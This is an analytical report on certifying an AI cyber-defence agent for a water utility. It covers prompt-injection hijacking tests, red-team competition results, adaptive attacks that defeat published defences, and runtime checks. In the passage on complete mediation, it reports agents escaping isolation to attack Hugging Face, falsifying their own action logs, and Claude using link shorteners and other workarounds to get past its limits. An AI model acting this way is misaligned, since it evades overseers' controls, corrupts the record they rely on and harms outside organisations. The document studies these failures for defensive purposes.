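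*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, describes tests of an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on the AgentDojo benchmark. The strongest attack included with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks aimed at this model. They developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and measured them on others, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's other three settings, though the testers had not designed them for those settings.

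That model is long obsolete, and its scores can't be applied to current models. But both figures come from the same model on the same kind of task, and the only change was that somebody had spent time studying it. An assessor who stopped at 11% would have measured the age of the attack collection rather than the model's resistance to attack.

CAISI also broke the results down by task. The average success rate across five planted tasks was 57%, but the rate varied widely between tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. An average like that is nearly useless to the water utility, which would want separate rates for opening a needless ticket and for disabling the night engineer's account.

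### Public competitions

Large competitions give the best recent evidence, because many people attack the same models at once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. An attack generally counted only if it got the agent to take a specified harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user.

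Every model failed at least once. The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three details in the results make these low rates less reassuring.

Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% is the share of about 12,000 attempts that succeeded. Participants beat it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The count by scenario matters more when an attacker has a particular goal and plenty of time.

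Total successes against each model also rose roughly linearly as attempts continued. If participants had been using up a limited stock of weaknesses, the rise would have slowed.

The attack success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, see the agent's response, and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of all attempts. Dziemian and colleagues reasonably use the 3.2% figure, but hopeless attempts by beginners lower it and make the models look safer.

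The test was harsher than real life because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker would usually have to find out. But it was also gentler, because they had only one turn and couldn't adapt to what the agent did next. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real deployments, but add that even a low rate matters for an agent that reads thousands of outside inputs a day. This concern applies to a defending agent, which reads outside inputs almost entirely.

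The comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the ranking stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), on an earlier contest with 22 models, also found Claude models the most robust. General ability was a poor predictor of robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but the attack success rate was 8.5% for Gemini and 4.8% for Kimi.

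After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. So if three models vote, an attack that gets past the strongest has a good chance of getting past the others too.

The contest has since become a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a separate bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. Those attacks would be closer to the utility's situation than attacks on a simulated inbox are.

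### Defences that looked perfect

An added defence, such as special instructions to the model or extra training against known attacks, may not fix the problem for a utility. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

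Two of the defences use instructions and formatting to keep the model working on the user's real request. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adapted attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In a separate contest, human participants found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other.

Nasr and colleagues gave themselves plenty of computing power and, in some cases, more knowledge of the model than an outsider would have. They argue that this is the right standard because an evaluation should measure the defence, not the attacker's resources. A certifier can assume a weaker attacker. A water utility, for example, may reasonably plan for a criminal gang with a few weeks to work. But the certificate should then state the attacker's assumed effort and access, because a rate is hard to interpret without them.

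### Developers' own figures

AI developers publish test results in the system cards that accompany new models, and these now often include prompt-injection rates. VentureBeat covered Anthropic's February 2026 card, Digital Applied (2026) analysed Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures as updated in August.

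| System | Test | Successful attacks | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic model, February 2026 | No added safeguards | 17.8% at the first attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| The same model | Added safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding agent, adaptive attacks | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding agent, adaptive attacks | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
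| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks typed in by the user | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks hidden in material the agent reads | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

Newer models seem to be getting harder to hijack. Fable 5's rate is about a fifth of Opus 4.8's in the same test, and Anthropic reports that the closely related Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan. But Fable 5's 0.41% can't be fairly compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77%, because the two companies used different attacks in different settings. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers in *A Survey on Agentic Security* and found the same problem across the field, which has few comparable measures beyond the attack success rate.

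The two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of about 75. The larger number is the relevant one for the utility because its attackers attack through the logs, but a salesperson could truthfully quote the smaller one.

In the February figures, repeated attempts raised the attack success rate from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% over 200. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly succeed, so the measured rate is well below what independence predicts. CAISI saw the same pattern in 2025, when trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Some scenarios probably resist nearly every attempt, while others fail after a few. The utility would therefore benefit from finding out which of the agent's four actions are easily attacked.

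Small tests can't establish how often attacks on a learned component will succeed. *SIR* (2026) tested three models on 50 cases in which agents operate a computer, and found the highest success rates for attacks that disrupt a service, at 100%, 75% and 75%. Water utilities worry about service disruption, but the category contained only four cases. Three successes out of four are consistent with a true rate from about 19% to 99%.

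### Proof for small neural networks

Mathematicians can sometimes prove properties of a small neural network for every possible input at once, as Torlak's tool does for Cedar rules. The best-known case is an experimental set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford used a tool called Reluplex to prove several properties of these networks, including that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds.

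The proof is possible because each unit in such a network does a simple calculation. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. For example, a network might have a single unit, h = max(0, 2x − 1), and an output y = 3 − h, where x is any number from 0 to 1. If 2x − 1 is negative, then h is 0 and y is 3. Otherwise h is at most 1, so y is at least 2. Checking these two cases proves that y never falls below 2 for any of the infinitely many values of x.

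Each unit can be in one of two states, so the 300 units in an ACAS Xu network have about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by showing that many units can only be in one state within the range in question. Some of the proofs still took more than a day. The tool also found an input that violated one of the expected properties, which a certifier would value at least as much as the proofs.

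Later tools can handle image classifiers with millions of learned numbers, but they usually check only a narrow property of these classifiers, such as whether slight changes to one particular picture can change its label. Large language models have hundreds of billions of learned numbers or more, and they use operations that don't split into two straight pieces.

The main difficulty is stating what to prove, and faster computers wouldn't remove it. "Straight ahead and approaching" can be defined as a range of five numbers. Nobody can write a similar formula for "logs that show real malware on WS-14", and such a formula could replace the agent as the detector. The image-classifier property doesn't help either, because it covers only slight changes to the input, and an attacker who writes log entries can make larger ones. An agent also calls its model many times in one investigation, and each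 answer affects what the agent reads next, so a proof about a single call would leave most of the investigation uncovered.

The utility could still use this kind of proof elsewhere in the chain. Suppose the detector that first flagged WS-14 is a small network whose inputs are the time between connections, the amount of data sent and the age of the outside address. An assessor could then try to prove that the detector always raises an alert when a machine contacts a new address once a minute and sends an amount of data within stated limits.

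### What a certifier can use

For ordinary alerts, a certifier can accept a measured error rate if the test conditions are stated with it. A usable statement would be that this version of the agent, with this prompt and these tools, made no wrong proposals on 3,000 alerts drawn at random from the utility's logs between January and March, so its error rate on such alerts is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If the utility changes the model or the prompt, the statement no longer applies to the agent in use.

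Attack tests are better for choosing between agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends using them to inform buyers about the risks of different models. The comparison is fair only if each agent faces the same scenarios and similar effort from attackers. Attacks that beat weak models rarely work on strong ones, so a test set built from attacks on weak models will make a strong model look nearly perfect.

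The utility can still use old attacks as a regression check, rerunning them after every update to see whether an old weakness has come back. It should run each attack several times, because a working attack doesn't succeed every time. If an attack succeeds on half its attempts, a single rerun will miss it half the time, and five reruns will miss it about 3% of the time. A failed check is a good reason to stop the update, but a pass is little evidence that the system will resist new attacks, as the jump from 11% to 81% showed.

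None of this gives a certifier an upper limit on what a determined attacker can achieve, especially one who waits until the assessment is over. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in the company's own alignment tests, noting that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It is safer to assume that somebody will eventually get the agent to propose any of its four actions, against any target it can name. The certifier then has to ask what the policy engine would do with each proposal.

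## Does a verified check make the whole chain safe?

If an attacker can eventually get the agent to propose anything, the utility depends on the policy engine to refuse the harmful proposals. A vendor might answer that this is fine, because it has proved the engine correct. Getting from a correct engine to a safe chain takes five claims:

1. The policy is right.
2. The engine implements the policy correctly.
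3. Every action passes the engine before it takes effect.
4. The facts that the engine consults are true.
5. Whatever the engine permits is tolerable, even when the agent does many permitted things in a row.

Even after proofs and careful review have established that the policy is right and that the engine implements it, the chain can still fail if an action bypasses the engine, the engine uses false data, or permitted actions together cause harm.

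### A complex part guarded by a simple one

Reliability engineers met a similar arrangement in the 1990s at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems for shutting down the reactor. Either system could shut it down alone. The main one ran about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was only that it fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup was hard-wired and far simpler, so an assessor might believe that its design had no faults. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out how to combine a failure rate for the complex system with a belief that the simple one is perfect.

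For false permits, the utility's chain has the same shape. A harmful action takes effect only if the agent proposes it and the check lets it through. Two numbers describe this:

- p_A is the chance that the agent proposes a harmful action on a randomly chosen alert.
- p_B is the chance that the check is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one harmful proposal it would let through.

The argument then takes three steps:

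```
P(false permit) = P(agent errs and check lets it through)
                ≤ P(agent errs and check is imperfect)
                = p_A × p_B
```

The inequality holds because a perfect check blocks every harmful proposal, so a false permit can occur only if the check is imperfect. The bound is cautious because it assumes an imperfect check fails every time the agent errs. The last step requires flaws in the check to be independent of the agent's errors. Any flaw existed before the alert arrived, so its existence gives no information about whether the agent will mishandle that alert.

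If p_A is 0.02 and p_B is 0.01, the chance of a false permit is at most 0.0002, or one alert in 5,000. At 200 alerts a day, that averages one false permit every 25 days. A single utility should not expect that pattern, because there is a 99% chance that its check is perfect and it never gets a false permit, and a 1% chance that its check is flawed and it gets as many as four a day.

An assessor can't multiply the failure rates of two language models in the same way, because their failures may coincide. Perfection avoids this problem because it is a property of the whole check and doesn't vary from alert to alert. This is probably the best theoretical reason to put a deterministic check behind the agent instead of a second model.

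If an attacker finds wording that makes the agent err every time, p_A becomes 1 and the bound rises fifty-fold, to 0.01. The bound still holds, because a perfect check refuses every harmful proposal, including those an attacker designs. But all the remaining protection comes from the check. Reducing the agent's error rate on ordinary alerts from 0.02 to 0.01 would not lower the bound against this attacker, while halving p_B would halve it.

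The 0.01 is the probability that a flaw exists, not the share of attacks that succeed. If there is a flaw, an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly.

Littlewood and Rushby think values of p_B from one in 100 to one in 10,000 are credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed component, though they admit that nobody has experience assessing such a probability. Their definition of "perfect" covers the whole channel, including its specification and the parts that aren't software, so it requires more than a proof of correctness. At the utility, p_B must therefore include the chance that some route bypasses the enforcement point or that the engine works from bad data. A proof about the Cedar rules reduces only one part of p_B.

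The independence has a further condition, which is that the assessor knows p_A and p_B. In practice, people estimate both, and their doubts may be connected. After watching the agent mishandle several alerts about pumps, an assessor might start to wonder whether anyone had explained the pumps properly to the people who wrote the rules. Littlewood and Rushby argue that such a connection can only come from causes common to both parts, such as shared equipment or a shared misunderstanding of the requirements. They set aside a probability C for these causes and assume the worst whenever one is present:

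```
P(false permit) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B
```

For a well-designed shutdown system they suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for the complex channel and 10⁻² for the simple one, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of that comes from common causes, and no improvement to either channel would remove it.

The utility's C would be much larger, because the agent and the engine rely on the same asset list. If the list wrongly describes WS-14 as an office machine, it gives the agent no reason to avoid isolating the machine and the engine no basis for blocking the action. Suppose one alert in 200 concerns a machine the list misdescribes. Counting those alerts as C gives 0.005 and raises the bound to about 0.0052, 26 times the product alone.

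An assessor who would rather not estimate C can use a result from Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the result as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". For example, an assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 0.02 and 90% confident that p_B is below 0.01 can be 85% confident that the chance of a false permit is below 0.0002. The result does not assume that the two doubts are independent, but it gives a confidence level rather than a single probability for the chain.

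### Whether every action passes the check

In 2026, two companies with far more security staff than a water utility found that their agents could act outside the intended limits.

The more serious case is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which got out through a shared service for fetching software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that the same service let the agents reach each other. OpenAI had meant to isolate them, but roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. The package service did not keep its users' activity separate, and the agents needed only the ordinary permissions for installing software. A policy engine that covered only the agents' tools would not have detected those messages.

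The counts are approximate because METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and a small fraction of the activity was missing from its data. The incident is poor evidence of how often an ordinary agent would behave like this, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability with some of the models' safeguards reduced. It is much better evidence that an unlisted route can exist even where skilled people believed they had closed every route.

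METR also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The utility's log should therefore come from the enforcement point, and an assessor shouldn't accept an agent's own account of what it did.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, and used link shorteners to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and withholds most details to protect the organisations involved.

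The shortened links are the most useful case for a designer. A shortened link shows one address and leads to another, so a check that examines only the address as written may approve a request without controlling where it goes, which is what the rule was meant to control. At the utility, the same thing could happen if the agent referred to a workstation by a nickname, and the engine and the network switch looked it up in different tables.

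*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. Removing a route is the surest way to achieve complete mediation, because there is then nothing to check. The utility can remove some routes, but a defending agent would be useless without a connection to the switches.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search through transcripts of the company's recent evaluations. In evaluations run inside Anthropic's sandbox tooling, the search found no model breaking through the boundary to reach outside systems. It did find that staff had misconfigured some sandboxes and that models had made use of the mistakes, though without compromising anything outside. The barrier's design held up better than its installation, so somebody has to inspect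 each installation, and inspect it again after the network changes.

Anthropic also added a classifier that looks for escape attempts and blocks the tool call before it runs. This probably helps, but the classifier is a learned component, so its reliability has to be measured as an error rate, and it can't establish complete mediation.

The utility could test for bypasses itself by switching off the enforcement point and having a tester use the agent's account and machine to attempt each of the four actions by every route anyone can think of. If an action still works, there is a way around the check. Passing the test proves little, because the tester may not think of a route like the package service.

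### Whether the inputs are true

Even if every request reaches the engine, the engine's decisions depend on the records it uses. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. Littlewood and Rushby trace this to a monitor that looked for faulty data. The aircraft was rolling faster than 40 degrees a second, but the monitor's designers had decided that no airliner could, so the monitor treated the readings as a fault and triggered an automatic reset.

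The monitor did what its designers had specified. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that "perfection" is the wrong way to describe how well a recorded property matches the real event it stands for. The match is better on some occasions than on others, so engineers have to measure it as a rate. The same applies to the `runsPumps` field in the asset list. It may be right for 199 out of 200 machines, but an attacker who learns which entry is wrong can start with that machine.

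Engineers usually allow a margin for error, but *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) shows that margins can fail in a way that is easy to miss. In its example, an agent that approves payments receives a record from a tool with a risk score of 0.46, labelled as a credit check. The policy allows approval if the score is at most 0.60 for a credit check or 0.52 for a sanctions screen. The label may be out of date, so that the score really came from a sanctions screen, and the true score may also be up to 0.10 higher.

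| What is wrong with the record | True score, at worst | Limit | Approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.46 | 0.60 | Safe |
| The score | 0.56 | 0.60 | Safe |
| The label | 0.46 | 0.52 | Safe |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 | Unsafe |

An assessor who checked the effects of a wrong score and a wrong label separately would pass this decision both times. *CAGE* proves that such certificates do not compose. A decision can be safe under every allowed error in the labels alone, and under every allowed error in the numbers alone, but unsafe when both are wrong, because the label determines which limit applies to the number.

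In the example, every score above 0.42 and up to 0.50 has this problem. That range is 0.08 wide, which is the smaller of the gap between the two limits (0.08) and the allowed drift (0.10). The paper proves that this rule holds for all policies that check one number against a limit that shifts with the label. If the limits differ only slightly, the range is therefore small.

CAGE avoids the problem by testing the combinations. It lists every label that the record might properly have, works out the worst allowed score under each, and permits the action only if every case passes. For the payment, the credit-check case passes at 0.56 against 0.60, but the sanctions case fails at 0.56 against 0.52, so the request goes to a human. When the policy consists of simple numerical limits, the whole calculation takes less than a microsecond.

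Delattre and colleagues compared this with ordinary gates, which check only the record as given. They used real transaction data and a policy they wrote for Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. Of 10,000 cases, 6,032 were safe as recorded but unsafe under some error within the allowed limits.

| Gate | Share of the 6,032 cases that it permitted |
| --- | --- |
| The exact policy, applied to the record | 100% |
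| A learned gate, applied to the record | 99.3% |
| A language model as judge | 92% |
| A language model that took the possible errors into account | 44%, varying widely |
| CAGE, applying the exact policy to every plausible record | 0% |
| CAGE-Lip, a version with a learned gate | 1.5% |

The engine permitted 100% of the cases because of how the researchers chose them. Every case was safe as recorded, and a correct engine permits whatever is safe as recorded. The figure therefore doesn't mean that an ordinary engine permits every unsafe action, or that 60% of normal decisions are at risk. The results for language models are more informative, because a model could in principle have noticed the danger. Even so, a larger model permitted up to 61% of the cases.

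In settings where the researchers did not seek out such cases, between 3.5% and 12% of decisions passed both separate checks but failed the combined one. French social-housing rules have the same structure because their income ceilings vary by zone. In test cases generated near those ceilings, an ordinary check granted all 1,773 applications of this kind, while CAGE granted none. It is still unknown whether deployed agents often encounter such cases. Delattre and colleagues looked for documented examples in real agent systems and found none, and they claim only that the mechanism exists.

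The extra safety reduces autonomy. On ordinary traffic, CAGE with an exact policy cleared 57% of transactions without a human, and 46% of decisions in a set of telemetry data. The versions with learned gates cleared between 2% and 14%. The guarantee also depends on fresh data. Scores for the same payment card drifted past the 0.10 allowance after about ten seconds, and the whole system's false-permit rate rose from 1.8% to 7.1% as the researchers let older records through. Those errors fell outside the limits CAGE had certified, so the certificate remained valid even though the system was making more errors.

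If any workstation on the utility's asset list might really be a pump workstation, a check that allows for one wrong label must require approval for every isolation, and the agent could isolate nothing by itself. To get any use from the method, the utility would have to specify which labels could plausibly be wrong, such as those of machines installed or moved since the last inspection. The engine could then permit the isolation of an office machine that has stood in the same place for two years and require approval for one that arrived last week. The guarantee would depend on the accuracy of the utility's records of which machines have been installed or moved.

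### Permitted actions in sequence

Delattre and colleagues certify one decision at a time and leave open the question of how actions accumulate. Littlewood and Rushby's bound also applies to a single demand. Even over a million demands, a perfect check guarantees only that each action it permits is acceptable by itself.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a vulnerability in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had exempted one common network-testing command. An instruction hidden in a code file could get the agent to read secret keys and then send them out through the address lookup that this command performs. As with the pump passwords and the contractor's ticket, the harm came from a sequence of steps that were each normal.

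At the utility, a rule that lets the agent isolate any office workstation also lets it isolate all of them, one after another. If the office has 60 workstations, an attacker who controls what the agent proposes could have it disconnect them all in one night without breaking a rule or needing malware.

The obvious remedy is to limit how often the agent can isolate machines. If the engine permits at most three isolations an hour, a hijacked agent can disconnect no more than 24 machines in an eight-hour night. But in the five trials in which Barbieri and colleagues' agents failed to act, the attacker infected seven machines. A defending agent that responded late to an outbreak of that size could isolate three machines, but would then have to wait or wake somebody while four more stayed connected. The utility therefore has to set the limit by estimating whether a hijacked agent or a delayed defense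 would do more harm.

A simpler rule can prevent some harmful outcomes. The utility needs someone on shift who can approve isolations, and the agent could disable those people's accounts one by one. A policy engine that counts the approvers on shift could refuse to disable an approver's account if that would leave fewer than two. A shift that starts with at least two would then keep at least two, however many actions follow, by the same induction that Sistla and colleagues used for secret data. The guarantee covers only the agent's actions, so the number could still fall below two if an approver goes home ill. This approach also works only for outcomes that someone has thought of and can express as a count or a label, which is harder for a condition such as "the office can still do its job in the morning."

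### False blocks and the need for a fallback

All the measures so far make the chain refuse more. Whether that makes it safer depends on what happens after a refusal.

Littlewood and Rushby treat unnecessary interventions as a separate kind of failure with its own cost. They consider a complex component that does all the work and a simple monitor that can stop it, an arrangement close to the utility's. In their formula, F_A is the rate at which the complex component errs:

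```
risk ≤ c1 × (M1 + F_A × P_B1) + c2 × (M2 + F_B × P_B2)
```

The part with c1, the cost of a missed error, corresponds to false permits at the utility. P_B1 is the chance that the monitor has a flaw that makes it miss errors. The part with c2, the cost of an unnecessary intervention, corresponds to false blocks. P_B2 is the chance that the monitor has a flaw that makes it intervene when it shouldn't, and F_B is how often it would do so if it had that flaw. M1 and M2 allow for faults in equipment that both components share.

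The agent's error rate affects only the risk of false permits. A one-in-1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect is enough to reduce that risk substantially, because it multiplies a rate that is already low. The risk of unnecessary interventions depends on the monitor alone. If such interventions have serious consequences, Littlewood and Rushby want the chance of imperfection to be about one in a million, or enough testing to show that even a flawed monitor would seldom intervene wrongly.

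Even this is optimistic for the utility, because the formula counts only flaws in the monitor. The approval rule is designed to delay isolating WS-14, so it will do so when isolation is urgent and nothing is flawed.

Designers who try too hard to avoid unnecessary interventions can make a system miss necessary ones. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks that fed them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. A separate device was monitoring the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to prevent false alarms. They suggest that monitoring how the fuel was distributed between the tanks would have given an earlier warning with little risk of a false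 one.

Aviation has a more developed answer to what should happen after the monitor steps in. In run-time assurance, a simple trusted monitor watches a complex component and hands control to a safe substitute when necessary. The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which control engineers proposed in 1998. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea's history and quote the engineer Lui Sha's summary of it as "using simplicity to control complexity".

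ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) turns the idea into requirements. ASTM, a standards organisation, wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft, and ASTM lists it as active. It offers a way to use functions that developers cannot assure by conventional means, including machine learning. Around such a function, the designer builds four trusted parts:

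- an input manager, which checks incoming data for validity and consistency
- a safety monitor, which detects that the aircraft is heading out of its safe limits
- a recovery function, which can keep it within them
- a switch, which gives control to whichever source the monitor selects

The standard's example is a system that the US Air Force has fitted to F-16 fighters to stop them flying into the ground. The untrusted component is the pilot, who might be disoriented or unconscious. An autopilot takes over only when impact is imminent, steers away from the ground and gives control back once the path is clear.

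The monitor has to act before the system reaches a safety limit, because recovery takes time. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) warns that by the time a monitor detects a coming violation, a physical system may already have no safe path left. The ASTM standard therefore sets the monitor's trigger some distance inside the safe limits and requires the designer to account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

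The standard defines coverage as the set of situations in which a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can also deal with it:

```
coverage = (situations some monitor covers) ∩ (situations some recovery function covers)
```

The designer must ensure that the system operates only within its coverage. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that any gap requires a new monitor, a new recovery function or a ban on operating there. They also say that the trusted parts need the same assurance level as the complex function's job, so a safety-critical job needs a safety-critical fallback.

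Judged this way, the utility's policy engine is only half of a run-time assurance system. It can detect that the agent is trying to isolate a pump workstation and refuse, but it then does nothing, which is safe only if the situation is stable. Operators can make a reactor safe by shutting it down, and an aircraft in flight, which has no such safe state, usually has a safe manoeuvre. A compromised network keeps getting worse while everyone waits, and disconnecting the pumps' controls may be worse still. Cyber defence has no general safe fallback, so the utility would have to find one for each action.

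| Action | If the chain wrongly permits it | If the chain wrongly refuses it | A possible fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open a ticket | Someone wastes a few minutes | Nobody hears about the alert | Send the duty operator a standard message |
| Block an outside address | A harmless service stops | Malware stays in contact with its owner | Block the address for ten minutes, then ask |
| Disable an account | A member of staff cannot log in | The intruder keeps using the account | Demand a fresh login with a second proof of identity |
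| Isolate a pump workstation | The pumps lose their controls | Malware may reach the pumps' controls | Cut the workstation's outside connections and keep its link to the pumps |

Each of these fallbacks is a plausible compromise, and each needs its own evidence. Cutting only WS-14's outside connections would stop an attacker from steering the malware, but it would not stop malware that already has its instructions or spreads through the internal network. A ten-minute block is less harmful than a permanent one, unless the attacker can trigger it again each time it expires.

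The best fallback for the pumps may be independent of the agent. Losing WS-14 for a night is tolerable if each pump has a local controller that can hold a safe setting for eight hours, or if staff can run the pumps by hand. The utility could demonstrate this by disconnecting the workstation during a planned test. Isolating the workstation would then be the safe response, and managers could reasonably let the agent do it without waiting for approval. Spending money on the pumps might improve the chain's safety more than proving more about its rules.

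Without such a fallback, the reasoning behind the ASTM standard would rule out letting the agent make decisions about pump workstations. The duty operator would have to make them instead, which adds a delay that the standard calls for designers to measure. If the agent takes about a minute, as Barbieri and colleagues' agents did, and the operator needs another ten to wake up, read the request and answer it, malware on WS-14 has about eleven minutes to spread.

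## What do established safety standards demand of such a chain?

A chain that is not trusted to act alone must wait for an operator. Safety standards for aircraft, factories, cars and weapons set out how much evidence is needed to justify that kind of trust. Each of the four standards below starts from the worst harm a failure could cause and requires more evidence as that harm becomes more severe. None of them was written for an agent that defends a network, and the water utility does not have to apply them to one, although IEC 61508 may already govern the safety equipment on its pumps.

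### DO-178C: aircraft software

Aviation regulators in the US, Europe and Canada accept DO-178C as the main route to approval for aircraft software. An aircraft's safety assessment assigns each piece of software a level from A to E, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet. An objective is a statement that needs evidence, for example that the requirements are accurate and consistent. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) lists the number of objectives and the test coverage required at each level.

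| Level | Worst result of a failure | Objectives | Strictest test coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 71 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Decision |
| C | A much heavier load on the crew, distress to passengers | 62 | Statement |
| D | Slight inconvenience | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

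Someone other than the author must do the checking for 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, but for only 2 of the 26 at level D.

The level depends on what the software is allowed to do. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel trained a neural network to find airport signs in camera images. They put the system at level D if it only reads the signs aloud to the pilot, level C if it can brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign and the pilot can override it, and level B or A if it guides an aircraft with no pilot. The network is the same in all three cases. The same reasoning would apply to the utility's agent. Opening tickets might be level D, and cutting off pump workstations might be level B if a night without pump controls could leave a hospital without water.

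*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that at level A, the developer must link four layers in both directions: system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code. The developer must be able to trace every requirement down to code and tests, and all code back up to a requirement. The utility's policy could meet this. "No pump workstation goes offline without human approval" leads to a requirement on the engine, then to the forbid rule, then to the requests that test it. The upward links may be more useful. The exception for critical alerts would have no requirement above it, so a reviewer would ask why it is there.

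DO-178C prescribes no particular way of working, so it does not rule out the short cycles a security team may need to change its rules every week. Umer compared two similar aerospace projects and reports that the one with short cycles took 76% less effort per requirement and still met the level A objectives. Verification took more effort, because the team repeated it in every cycle. This is weak evidence, because there were only two projects and they may have differed in other ways.

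### Testing the pump rule to level A

Test coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Statement coverage means every statement has run at least once, and decision coverage means every decision has been both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, also requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the other conditions stay fixed.

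Take the pump rule again, with G, P and H standing for the same facts as before. The engine allows an isolation when:

```
G ∧ (¬P ∨ H)
```

Three yes-or-no conditions give eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | G: from the agent | P: runs pumps | H: approved | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | No | No | Allow |
| 2 | No | No | No | Deny |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Deny |
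| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in G, tests 1 and 3 only in P, and tests 3 and 4 only in H. The answer changes within each pair. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* shows that n conditions joined by "and" need n + 1 tests, and the same number is enough for this mixture of "and" and "or".

Tests 1 and 2 alone would give decision coverage, because one ends in "allow" and the other in "deny". A level B developer could therefore meet the coverage criterion without testing a pump workstation, though the written requirement about pumps should lead to a separate test.

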